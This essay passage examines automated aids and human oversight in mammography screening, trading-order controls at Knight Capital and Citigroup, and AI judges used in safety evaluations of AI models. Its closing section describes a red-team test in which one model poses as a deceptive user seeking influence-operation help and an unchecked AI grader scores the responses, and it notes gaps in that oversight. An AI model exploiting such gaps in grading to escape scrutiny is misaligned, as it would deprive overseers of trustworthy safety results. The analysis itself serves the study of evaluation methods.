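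The FDA's role in both pilots is also unsettled. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

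## Mammography: computer aid under a radiologist who decides

A common response to doubts about an automated system is to have it only advise, without sign-off authority, while a doctor decides every case. Breast screening has tried this on a large scale. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marked suspicious spots, and a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. ENIQ would call this software an aid. The radiologist was supposed to read the whole image anyway, so the marks seemed able only to help or, at worst, waste some time.

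### CAD in ordinary clinics

Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states began using the same computer-aided detection (CAD) product. Their radiologists then recalled women after 13.2% of mammograms, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. They found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms as before. Sensitivity rose, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out chance. By one estimate from these data, finding one more cancer would take about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies.

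Most of these mammograms were on film, and the radiologists were new to the software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether that explained the result. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, at 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009. CAD did not improve diagnostic accuracy, even when they left out each radiologist's first year of using it.

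| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither comparison was a randomised trial, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases. To allow for differences between radiologists, Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. These radiologists found 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it. The result is worrying, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. Only about one in eight of their readings were done without CAD.

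Clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) regardless. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms for Medicare patients. According to Lehman and colleagues, Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram and many private insurers paid over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year. Insurers paid for each use, so a clinic earned the same whether or not CAD improved its readings.

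### Why the marks did not help

The early laboratory studies measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, but a radiologist has to decide which marks to believe. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues considered, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the same women's images. A radiologist can easily dismiss the one useful mark among so many false ones, as the analysts at Braidwood dismissed a correct warning.

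Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them. This suggests that the software had partly replaced their own judgment, although they still made every decision.

### Automation bias among mammogram readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how far radiologists would follow wrong advice from an AI system. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

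| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the veterans chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The experiment probably overstates the danger in a clinic. A reader who picks a neighbouring category may still make the right decision about recall, and users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to practice because the AI was simulated. The results don't include a group reading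 without suggestions, so it's unclear how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

A smaller experiment published in July 2026 fills that gap. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity on 14 cancers that the tool had missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less closely. On normal cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so false marks did not mislead them in the same way.

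This suggests how an accurate assistant can fail to improve the result. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the software marks. Suppose that it raises the radiologist's detection rate by *g* on the cancers it marks and lowers it by *l* on those it doesn't. Then

overall change in sensitivity = *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*

If *l* is 32 percentage points, the drop in Chen's experiment, software that marks 90% of cancers must raise detection of those cancers by about 4 points to break even. Software that marks 70% must raise it by about 14 points, and a radiologist who already finds 85% of the marked cancers can gain at most 15. The 32-point figure is very rough because it comes from ten readers and 14 missed cancers, but a much smaller drop would still offset much of the benefit.

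Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects readers from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not sway very experienced ones, though only nine readers took part. Reading the image correctly may not stop an AI error from affecting the patient's care. In a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received misleading risk estimates and changed their plan for the patient to match the AI's mistake in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.

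### How the MASAI trial divided the work

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. This is expensive for what it adds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A Swedish randomised trial called MASAI tested whether software could choose which women needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to this procedure:

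1. **Score.** The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. **Assign readers.** Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.
3. **Read.** The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to read the image before turning the marks on.
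4. **Decide.** The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or sent a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instruction for the riskiest 1% was to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

A radiologist therefore read every image. The software had authority only over whether a second radiologist would also read it, which its score alone determined. The software also failed safely, since the 342 examinations it couldn't process went to standard double reading.

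*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, the recalls and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results and added interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

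| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The workload fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers. The increase in recalls was small enough to be due to chance, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

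The trial showed that the new procedure was not much worse for interval cancers, but did not show that it was better. Before the trial began, the researchers had decided to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lower workload. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, a difference of only 11 cancers.

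The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the trial calculated sensitivity as the share of known cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. With the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78%. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a life, or it may lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have done harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade early cancers did not increase. These findings are encouraging, but later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

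An earlier safety check, on the first 80,000 participants, was much looser. Lång and colleagues required the AI group to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000, so the new procedure could have found about two fifths fewer cancers than standard reading and still passed. It actually found 6.1 per 1,000.

### Assistants and machines with a defined task

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways of using AI in screening. AI can replace one of two radiologists as an independent reader, sort examinations by risk, or advise radiologists before they decide. The MASAI trial used AI both to sort examinations and to advise radiologists.

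An assistive system is hard to evaluate because its output takes effect only through a person's judgement. When a radiologist using CAD missed a cancer, the software might have failed to mark it, the radiologist might have ignored the mark, or marks elsewhere might have distracted the radiologist. A clinic's records would show only that the radiologist had missed it. The manufacturer could always reply that the software was only an aid, and nobody had stated in advance how much it should improve readings.

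When AI reads mammograms independently, researchers can compare its verdicts with later test results and measure how often it misses the same cancers as the radiologist. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues studied this design in Sweden. AuntMinnie reports that AI with one radiologist, and even AI alone, performed about as well as two radiologists.

Sorting by risk falls in between. The MASAI trial could compare the whole procedure with double reading, using a limit set beforehand, which nobody had done for CAD in American clinics. But the trial can't separate the effects of sending high-scoring examinations to two readers, marking the images, and instructing readers to recall the riskiest 1%. Its success also doesn't prove that a defined task made the difference, because Transpara is a more recent kind of software, developed on more than 200,000 examinations, and the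 researchers limited its marks to about 30% of images to disturb readers less.

Sorting mammograms by risk score can itself affect how radiologists read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that radiologists may unconsciously change their standards when a list contains more cancer than usual. The opposite could happen with a list of low scores. In MASAI, the only radiologist reading a low-risk mammogram knew that the software had scored it low-risk. Chen's readers did worst in that situation when the software was wrong. The radiologist was therefore not a fully independent check on the score. Standard practice in the region has a similar weakness, because the second reader can see the first reader's assessment.

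### What the remaining reader contributes

Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, since the procedure still needs at least one radiologist. The best argument for keeping that radiologist is that a trial can measure only the failures that occur during it. MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one version of one AI system, in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. A new scanner or a faulty software update could cause errors that the trial could not have measured. A radiologist may also know things that the images don't show. MASAI's radiologists could recall a woman who had reported a lump if they could not safely call her mammogram normal, and could ask for a new image if the first was poor.

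This argument is convincing for failures that are easy to notice, such as a badly positioned image or a sudden increase in high scores. It is much less convincing for a faint cancer in an image with a low score, where the evidence on automation bias suggests that the reader will be less alert. A clinic could also catch some of these failures without having a radiologist look at every image, by asking women about symptoms separately and monitoring the distribution of scores.

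The remaining reader probably found some cancers that the software had ranked too low. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, 34 to 44 of the 338 cancers were in examinations that only one radiologist read. A programme that left all of those examinations unread would have missed these cancers.

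Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Lång calls the bar for starting "rather low", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. That makes monitoring important, because a region with a different scanner or a newer version of the software would be relying on a trial of a different setup. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that a trial of 700,000 women at 30 UK sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader, which would still leave one person reading each mammogram.

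Removing the remaining radiologist from low-risk examinations would save many more readings, because most mammograms are normal. If nobody had read MASAI's examinations with risk scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have done about 37,000 fewer readings, bringing the total to about 78% below standard double reading instead of 44%. The software would then have the authority to clear women without a radiologist, as ChestLink does for some chest X-rays.

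Because a person still reads every mammogram, trials like MASAI can help show whether that would be safe. Researchers can count the cancers that radiologists found among the low scores and add the interval cancers that appeared later. They would have hundreds of real cancers to study, whereas the analysts at Ringhals may have had no cracks to find. But MASAI's radiologists knew the scores, so low scores may have led them to overlook some of the cancers the software missed. Blind readings of a random sample, like those hospitals could use to check cleared X-rays, would give a fairer count.

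## Trading orders: automatic limits at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Trading software sends orders to stock exchanges in thousandths or even millionths of a second, so nobody has time to review each one as a radiologist can review every mammogram. Before an order leaves the firm, other software compares it with preset limits and either passes or blocks it. These checks have only stop authority, but nobody reviews an order that passes, so the firm's software as a whole has the authority to release it.

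The main danger is that a faulty program repeats its error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) gave the example of one that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### The US market access rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Only registered brokers can be members of US exchanges, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. Some brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, in some cases without any checks. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them. The rule ended unchecked access, known as "naked" access. It also covers brokers' trading with their own money.

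A broker with access to an exchange must have:

- checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like an error because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order;
- direct and exclusive control over those checks;
- a review, at least once a year, of whether they work;
- a yearly certificate from its chief executive that the checks and procedures comply with the rule and that the review has taken place.

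Exclusive control matters because customers have a reason to want loose checks if those checks might block their orders. The SEC understood that some brokers relied only on assurances from customers that they had suitable controls. Under a narrow exception, a customer that is itself a registered broker may run specific checks if it is better placed to do so. During the consultation, some firms argued that exchanges should run certain checks because an exchange can treat all orders alike. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible.

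The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls and lets each broker choose the numbers. It sets no maximum order size and no pass mark on known bad orders like the one for software that inspects steam generator tubes. A program that enforces a limit only compares two numbers, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. The hard parts are choosing a sensible limit and making the comparison early enough to stop the order.

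### Knight Capital's missed server

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure of 1 August 2012 back nine years:

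1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how much of a parent order it had already filled. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.
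4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff, each reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

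After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Its technology staff looked for the problem while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which let Power Peg run there as well.

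Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. Some other traders were hurt and others benefited. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

The new code worked, but one server was running something else, so more testing of the new code would probably not have prevented this. Freezing a qualified version, as the developers of the Ringhals model did, protects an operator only if somebody confirms that every machine is running that version. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

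### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had several controls, but most examined orders before they reached the router, when nothing was wrong with them yet. No control compared what left the router with what had entered it, although 212 parent orders going in and millions of orders coming out would have been easy to spot. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. Knight also had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders like these 212, which Knight had received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction.

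The capital limits were no more effective. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, so if they had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

Knight relied on people watching a monitoring tool to enforce its limits. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they had come from. Knight knew how to build something better, because one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies.

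### What the chief executive signed

Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, less than five months earlier. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed, but still found the certificate defective.

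A better-worded certificate would have been false. The eight senior employees who signed supporting certificates all believed that Knight complied, but their belief was based on an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The assessment didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete, and the chief executive knew when signing that staff were still revising it.

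An earlier incident should have prompted a broader review. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one Knight desk kept using the test data and produced automated price quotes from it when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order imposed nothing on the chief executive.

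### Limits set too high

A limit connected to order entry can still be too high to be effective. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle charges under the same rule. For a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, one of its limits allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' normal trading.

Firms have a reason to set loose limits. Blocking a correct order delays the firm and may lose it a customer, while other people in the market bear part of the cost of a wrong one. The rule still lets each firm choose its limits, because a limit that suits a broker with small private customers would keep one that serves large funds from doing its normal business. Regulators often learn that a limit was too high only after an order that should have been blocked has gone through.

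### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A similar but larger mistake happened in London on 2 May 2022. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the result was a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

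The trader then checked the total in a field that showed the wrong value. The field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, but its data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

The order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could override.

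| Limit | Kind | Setting on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard | $2 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | Hard | 200 million |
| Value of one order | Soft | $50 million |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | Soft | 30% |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million |
| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None |

The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, or 56% of the basket by value. The rest got past them because the limits applied to each order separately. A basket of *n* orders, each capped at *L*, can still total *n* × *L*, so 349 orders under a $2 billion cap could reach nearly $700 billion. The cap was very loose even for single orders. The average order in the trader's intended basket would have been about $166,000, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the limit.

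Knight's router had exposed the same weakness. Checking the size of each child order would not have stopped millions of small ones, so Knight needed a limit on their total size.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of whole baskets since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the firm had never extended it to the London desk. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but it didn't cover orders that went through the firm's trading algorithms, as these did. The FCA found that either block would have cancelled every order in the basket.

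### 711 warnings in one window

The trader still had a chance to stop the remaining orders. The system displayed 711 warnings in a single window, 65 for hard blocks and the rest for soft ones, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The system offered a choice between overriding all the soft warnings and cancelling the whole basket, and it didn't require the trader to scroll down first.

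The most useful warning, that the basket exceeded $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. It didn't give the basket's total value, which the firm calls "Wave notional", because the missing market data had affected this check too. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader overrode the warnings without reading them all. A second window then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

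The automatic blocks stopped more than half of the basket, even though they were poorly set. The trader could have cancelled the rest but approved all of it. Citigroup had given the trader hundreds of warnings that all looked alike and a button to dismiss them together, so the approval doesn't show that traders can't judge orders.

Traders had also seen such windows before. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter and said it often appeared because of problems with market data. As at Braidwood, people had got used to harmless warnings. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. The firm could have used the override records to find warnings that traders dismissed almost every time, which were unlikely to stop them when it mattered.

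### How $1.4 billion of shares reached the market

The 291 remaining orders went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, CitiSmart, which lost or suspended most of them for various reasons.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
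| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because of missing data and market holidays, not because of their size. Most of the later suspensions came from a limit on how fast the system could send messages. Another control was supposed to suspend an order if the share price moved too far, but it stopped only eight. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since.

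Citigroup lost $48 million, and would have lost far more if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. By the time the trader cancelled the orders, about 14 minutes after they had reached CitiSmart, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries.

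Two teams should have noticed the problem before the trader did. The desk that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the staff covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were reading news services and calling other desks to find out why the market was falling. The second team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the first team at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later. If the sales had continued at their average rate until the 9:31 email, Citigroup would have sold about $2 billion more in shares.

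### Earlier warnings and the fines

The PRA treated the case as more serious because it had been criticising Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades and asked them to assess themselves. Citigroup reported weaknesses in all 11 areas and planned 59 improvements. It kept the PRA informed and fixed a large majority of the problems its internal reviewers had found during the period, but it did not add the basket limit until after the incident.

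Some of the earlier failures were in the controls themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a value limit in a price-quoting system without the required approval, and 31 of them were increases. Citigroup also switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. A software bug then disabled other checks, including one for duplicate orders. In May 2021 the system sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and more than a million in all. An exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff didn't, because the disabled check produced no alerts.

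The Citigroup case shows why a firm should test its controls together. Citigroup tested each system separately, and the PRA said that following trades across several systems could have exposed gaps between them. A simple test of this kind would be to enter an implausibly large basket in a test environment and see how far it got.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, calls this the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a tiny fraction of its loss. In both cases, regulators penalised the company.

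Within 11 days, Citigroup cut the hard limit on a single order to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5%, and added hard blocks for baskets over $4 billion and for orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading. The firm could have made these simple changes years earlier. Smaller mistakes could still get past the new limits. If a trader typed one zero too many in the value field, a $58 million basket would become $580 million, which is below the new basket limit, so a soft warning might be the only remaining check.

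### European rules on testing and kill switches

European law is more specific than the US rule about how firms should manage trading algorithms. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. British regulators still apply it. It follows an algorithm through several stages:

1. **Testing.** The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems and check that it works properly with each exchange. The tests must show that it won't behave in unintended ways or contribute to a disorderly market.
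2. **Approval.** Someone whom senior management has designated must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record who made a change and who approved it.
3. **Cautious release.** Before using the algorithm, the firm must limit the number of securities and exchanges involved, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of the positions.
4. **Emergency stop.** The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from.
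5. **Yearly self-assessment.** The firm's risk managers must review its algorithms, controls and compliance and write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, where the firm has any, and senior management must approve it.

The yearly review includes stress tests at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The tests could reveal a monitoring tool that falls behind when trading is heavy, as Knight's did. They don't show whether a limit is set at the right level.

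A kill switch helps only once somebody realises that the firm's own orders are the problem, and both Knight and Citigroup were slow to do so. Knight had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. At Citigroup, the trader saw at 9:07 that something was wrong but needed more than three minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders. A kill switch is a useful backup, but in fast markets a firm has to rely mainly on automatic limits.

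### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reports that a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators found the required limits in use at most investment firms. The review followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. This was apparently the Citigroup incident, in which the firm sold shares in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

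The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about 10 firms. All had adequate limits, and their self-assessments had improved since 2018. The weaknesses were in how firms managed those limits. Some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how the limits worked. Some self-assessments left out parts of the rules. At some firms, tests in simulated markets covered too few situations.

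These gaps resemble what went wrong at Citigroup and Knight. Nobody at Citigroup reviewed the price threshold for more than two years, and Knight's staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only list them. The review also describes a good practice at some firms, which look for algorithm changes that staff should have classified as material but didn't.

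ESMA followed its review with guidance in February 2026. The ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) isn't binding, but it explains how regulators should read the existing rules:

- Firms must have hard blocks. Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended.
- A limit that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block. Traders also must not get round one by splitting an order into smaller pieces.
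- Any change to a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments.
- Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order's details again.
- Repeated soft warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading.

The last two points seem to fit Citigroup's case closely. Re-entering the details might not have been enough, though, because a trader who has confused two fields could repeat the mistake. Requiring the trader to type the basket's total value in dollars would be a better test, since the system could compare it with its own figure.

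ESMA also counts a trade as algorithmic if an algorithm has set the order's price, timing or quantity, even when a trader has to authorise it. The rules therefore still apply after human approval. This is sensible given the Citigroup case, where the trader's approval added very little protection.

A firm that buys software from another company also remains fully responsible for it. The firm must help set the limits and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. For algorithms that use AI, ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It recommends that firms consider a new test whenever they retrain a machine learning component, and expects them to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions.

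### Who answers for the limits

In trading, software decides each order, while identifiable people are accountable for the limits it enforces. In the US, the chief executive certifies these limits every year. In Europe, a designated person authorises each algorithm and senior management approves the yearly report. None of these people has to see individual orders.

This division gives people a task they can do. Nobody can judge 1,500 trades a second, but a small group can spend a week deciding how much the firm may risk in a day. They can also fully understand the limit, even if they don't understand the algorithm behind the orders, because a limit depends only on things like price, quantity and total value. A limit that is set correctly and connected to order entry caps the loss from many kinds of error, including ones nobody has anticipated.

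However, an order can be wrong and still pass every limit. If the Citigroup trader had sold $58 million of the wrong shares, no limit would have blocked the order. The rules allow such mistakes because the firm can usually afford them. They are meant to prevent errors large enough to threaten the firm or disrupt the market, so the limits matter most when they apply to totals.

Certification can become a formality. Knight's chief executive relied on eight colleagues, who relied on an assessment that had never considered the failure that occurred. A signature can't make up for such a gap, but it gives an executive a reason to ask how the controls could fail and lets a regulator hold the firm to a specific statement. The regulator's order against Knight penalised only the company, however, which weakens the personal incentive. A certificate would be more useful if the executive had to attach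 the results of a test in which staff sent deliberately wrong orders through the whole system and recorded which ones the controls failed to stop.

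## How AI judges are used in safety evaluations of AI models

A trading limit compares two numbers, so a firm can know in advance which orders it will block. Safety evaluations of AI models are harder to automate, because checking whether a new model gives dangerous help or misleads its users requires reading what it writes. Models write far more than people can read, so developers use AI judges for much of the reading.

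### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a new test about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. It works like this:

1. Policy experts at Anthropic write 16 scenarios. Each gives an imaginary user a persona, a goal and tactics. One user wants to profile dissidents, for example, and another wants a network of fictitious citizens to post on live platforms.
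2. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user. It holds ten conversations per scenario with the model under test and reveals its deceptive purpose bit by bit.
3. A grader compares each conversation with a rubric for that type of risk. Partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful.
4. Anthropic calculates the share of the 160 conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.
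5. Policy experts read transcripts and describe how the model differs from its predecessor.

Anthropic names the model that plays the user but not the grader. The grader is probably a model too, since the company runs similar tests across many policy areas and its single-question tests cover seven languages. If so, people work at the start and end of this process but don't check the grading in between, and a wrong grade goes into the published rate unless it belongs to a transcript that the experts read. The judge therefore has sign-off authority over individual grades, the fourth step on ENIQ's ladder, even though it only advises on the release.

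The experts' reading is useful, but it is meant to describe the model's behaviour. Anthropic's account of these tests doesn't report a blind check of the grader on a random sample.

The number of conversations also makes the test look stronger than it is. If the model behaved well in all 160 and they were independent, its true failure rate would be below about 1.9%, with 95% confidence. But the conversations come from only 16 scenarios, and the ten from each scenario tend to be similar. If each scenario counted as a single case, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 17%. The correct upper limit is between the two, depending on how much the conversations in a scenario differ.

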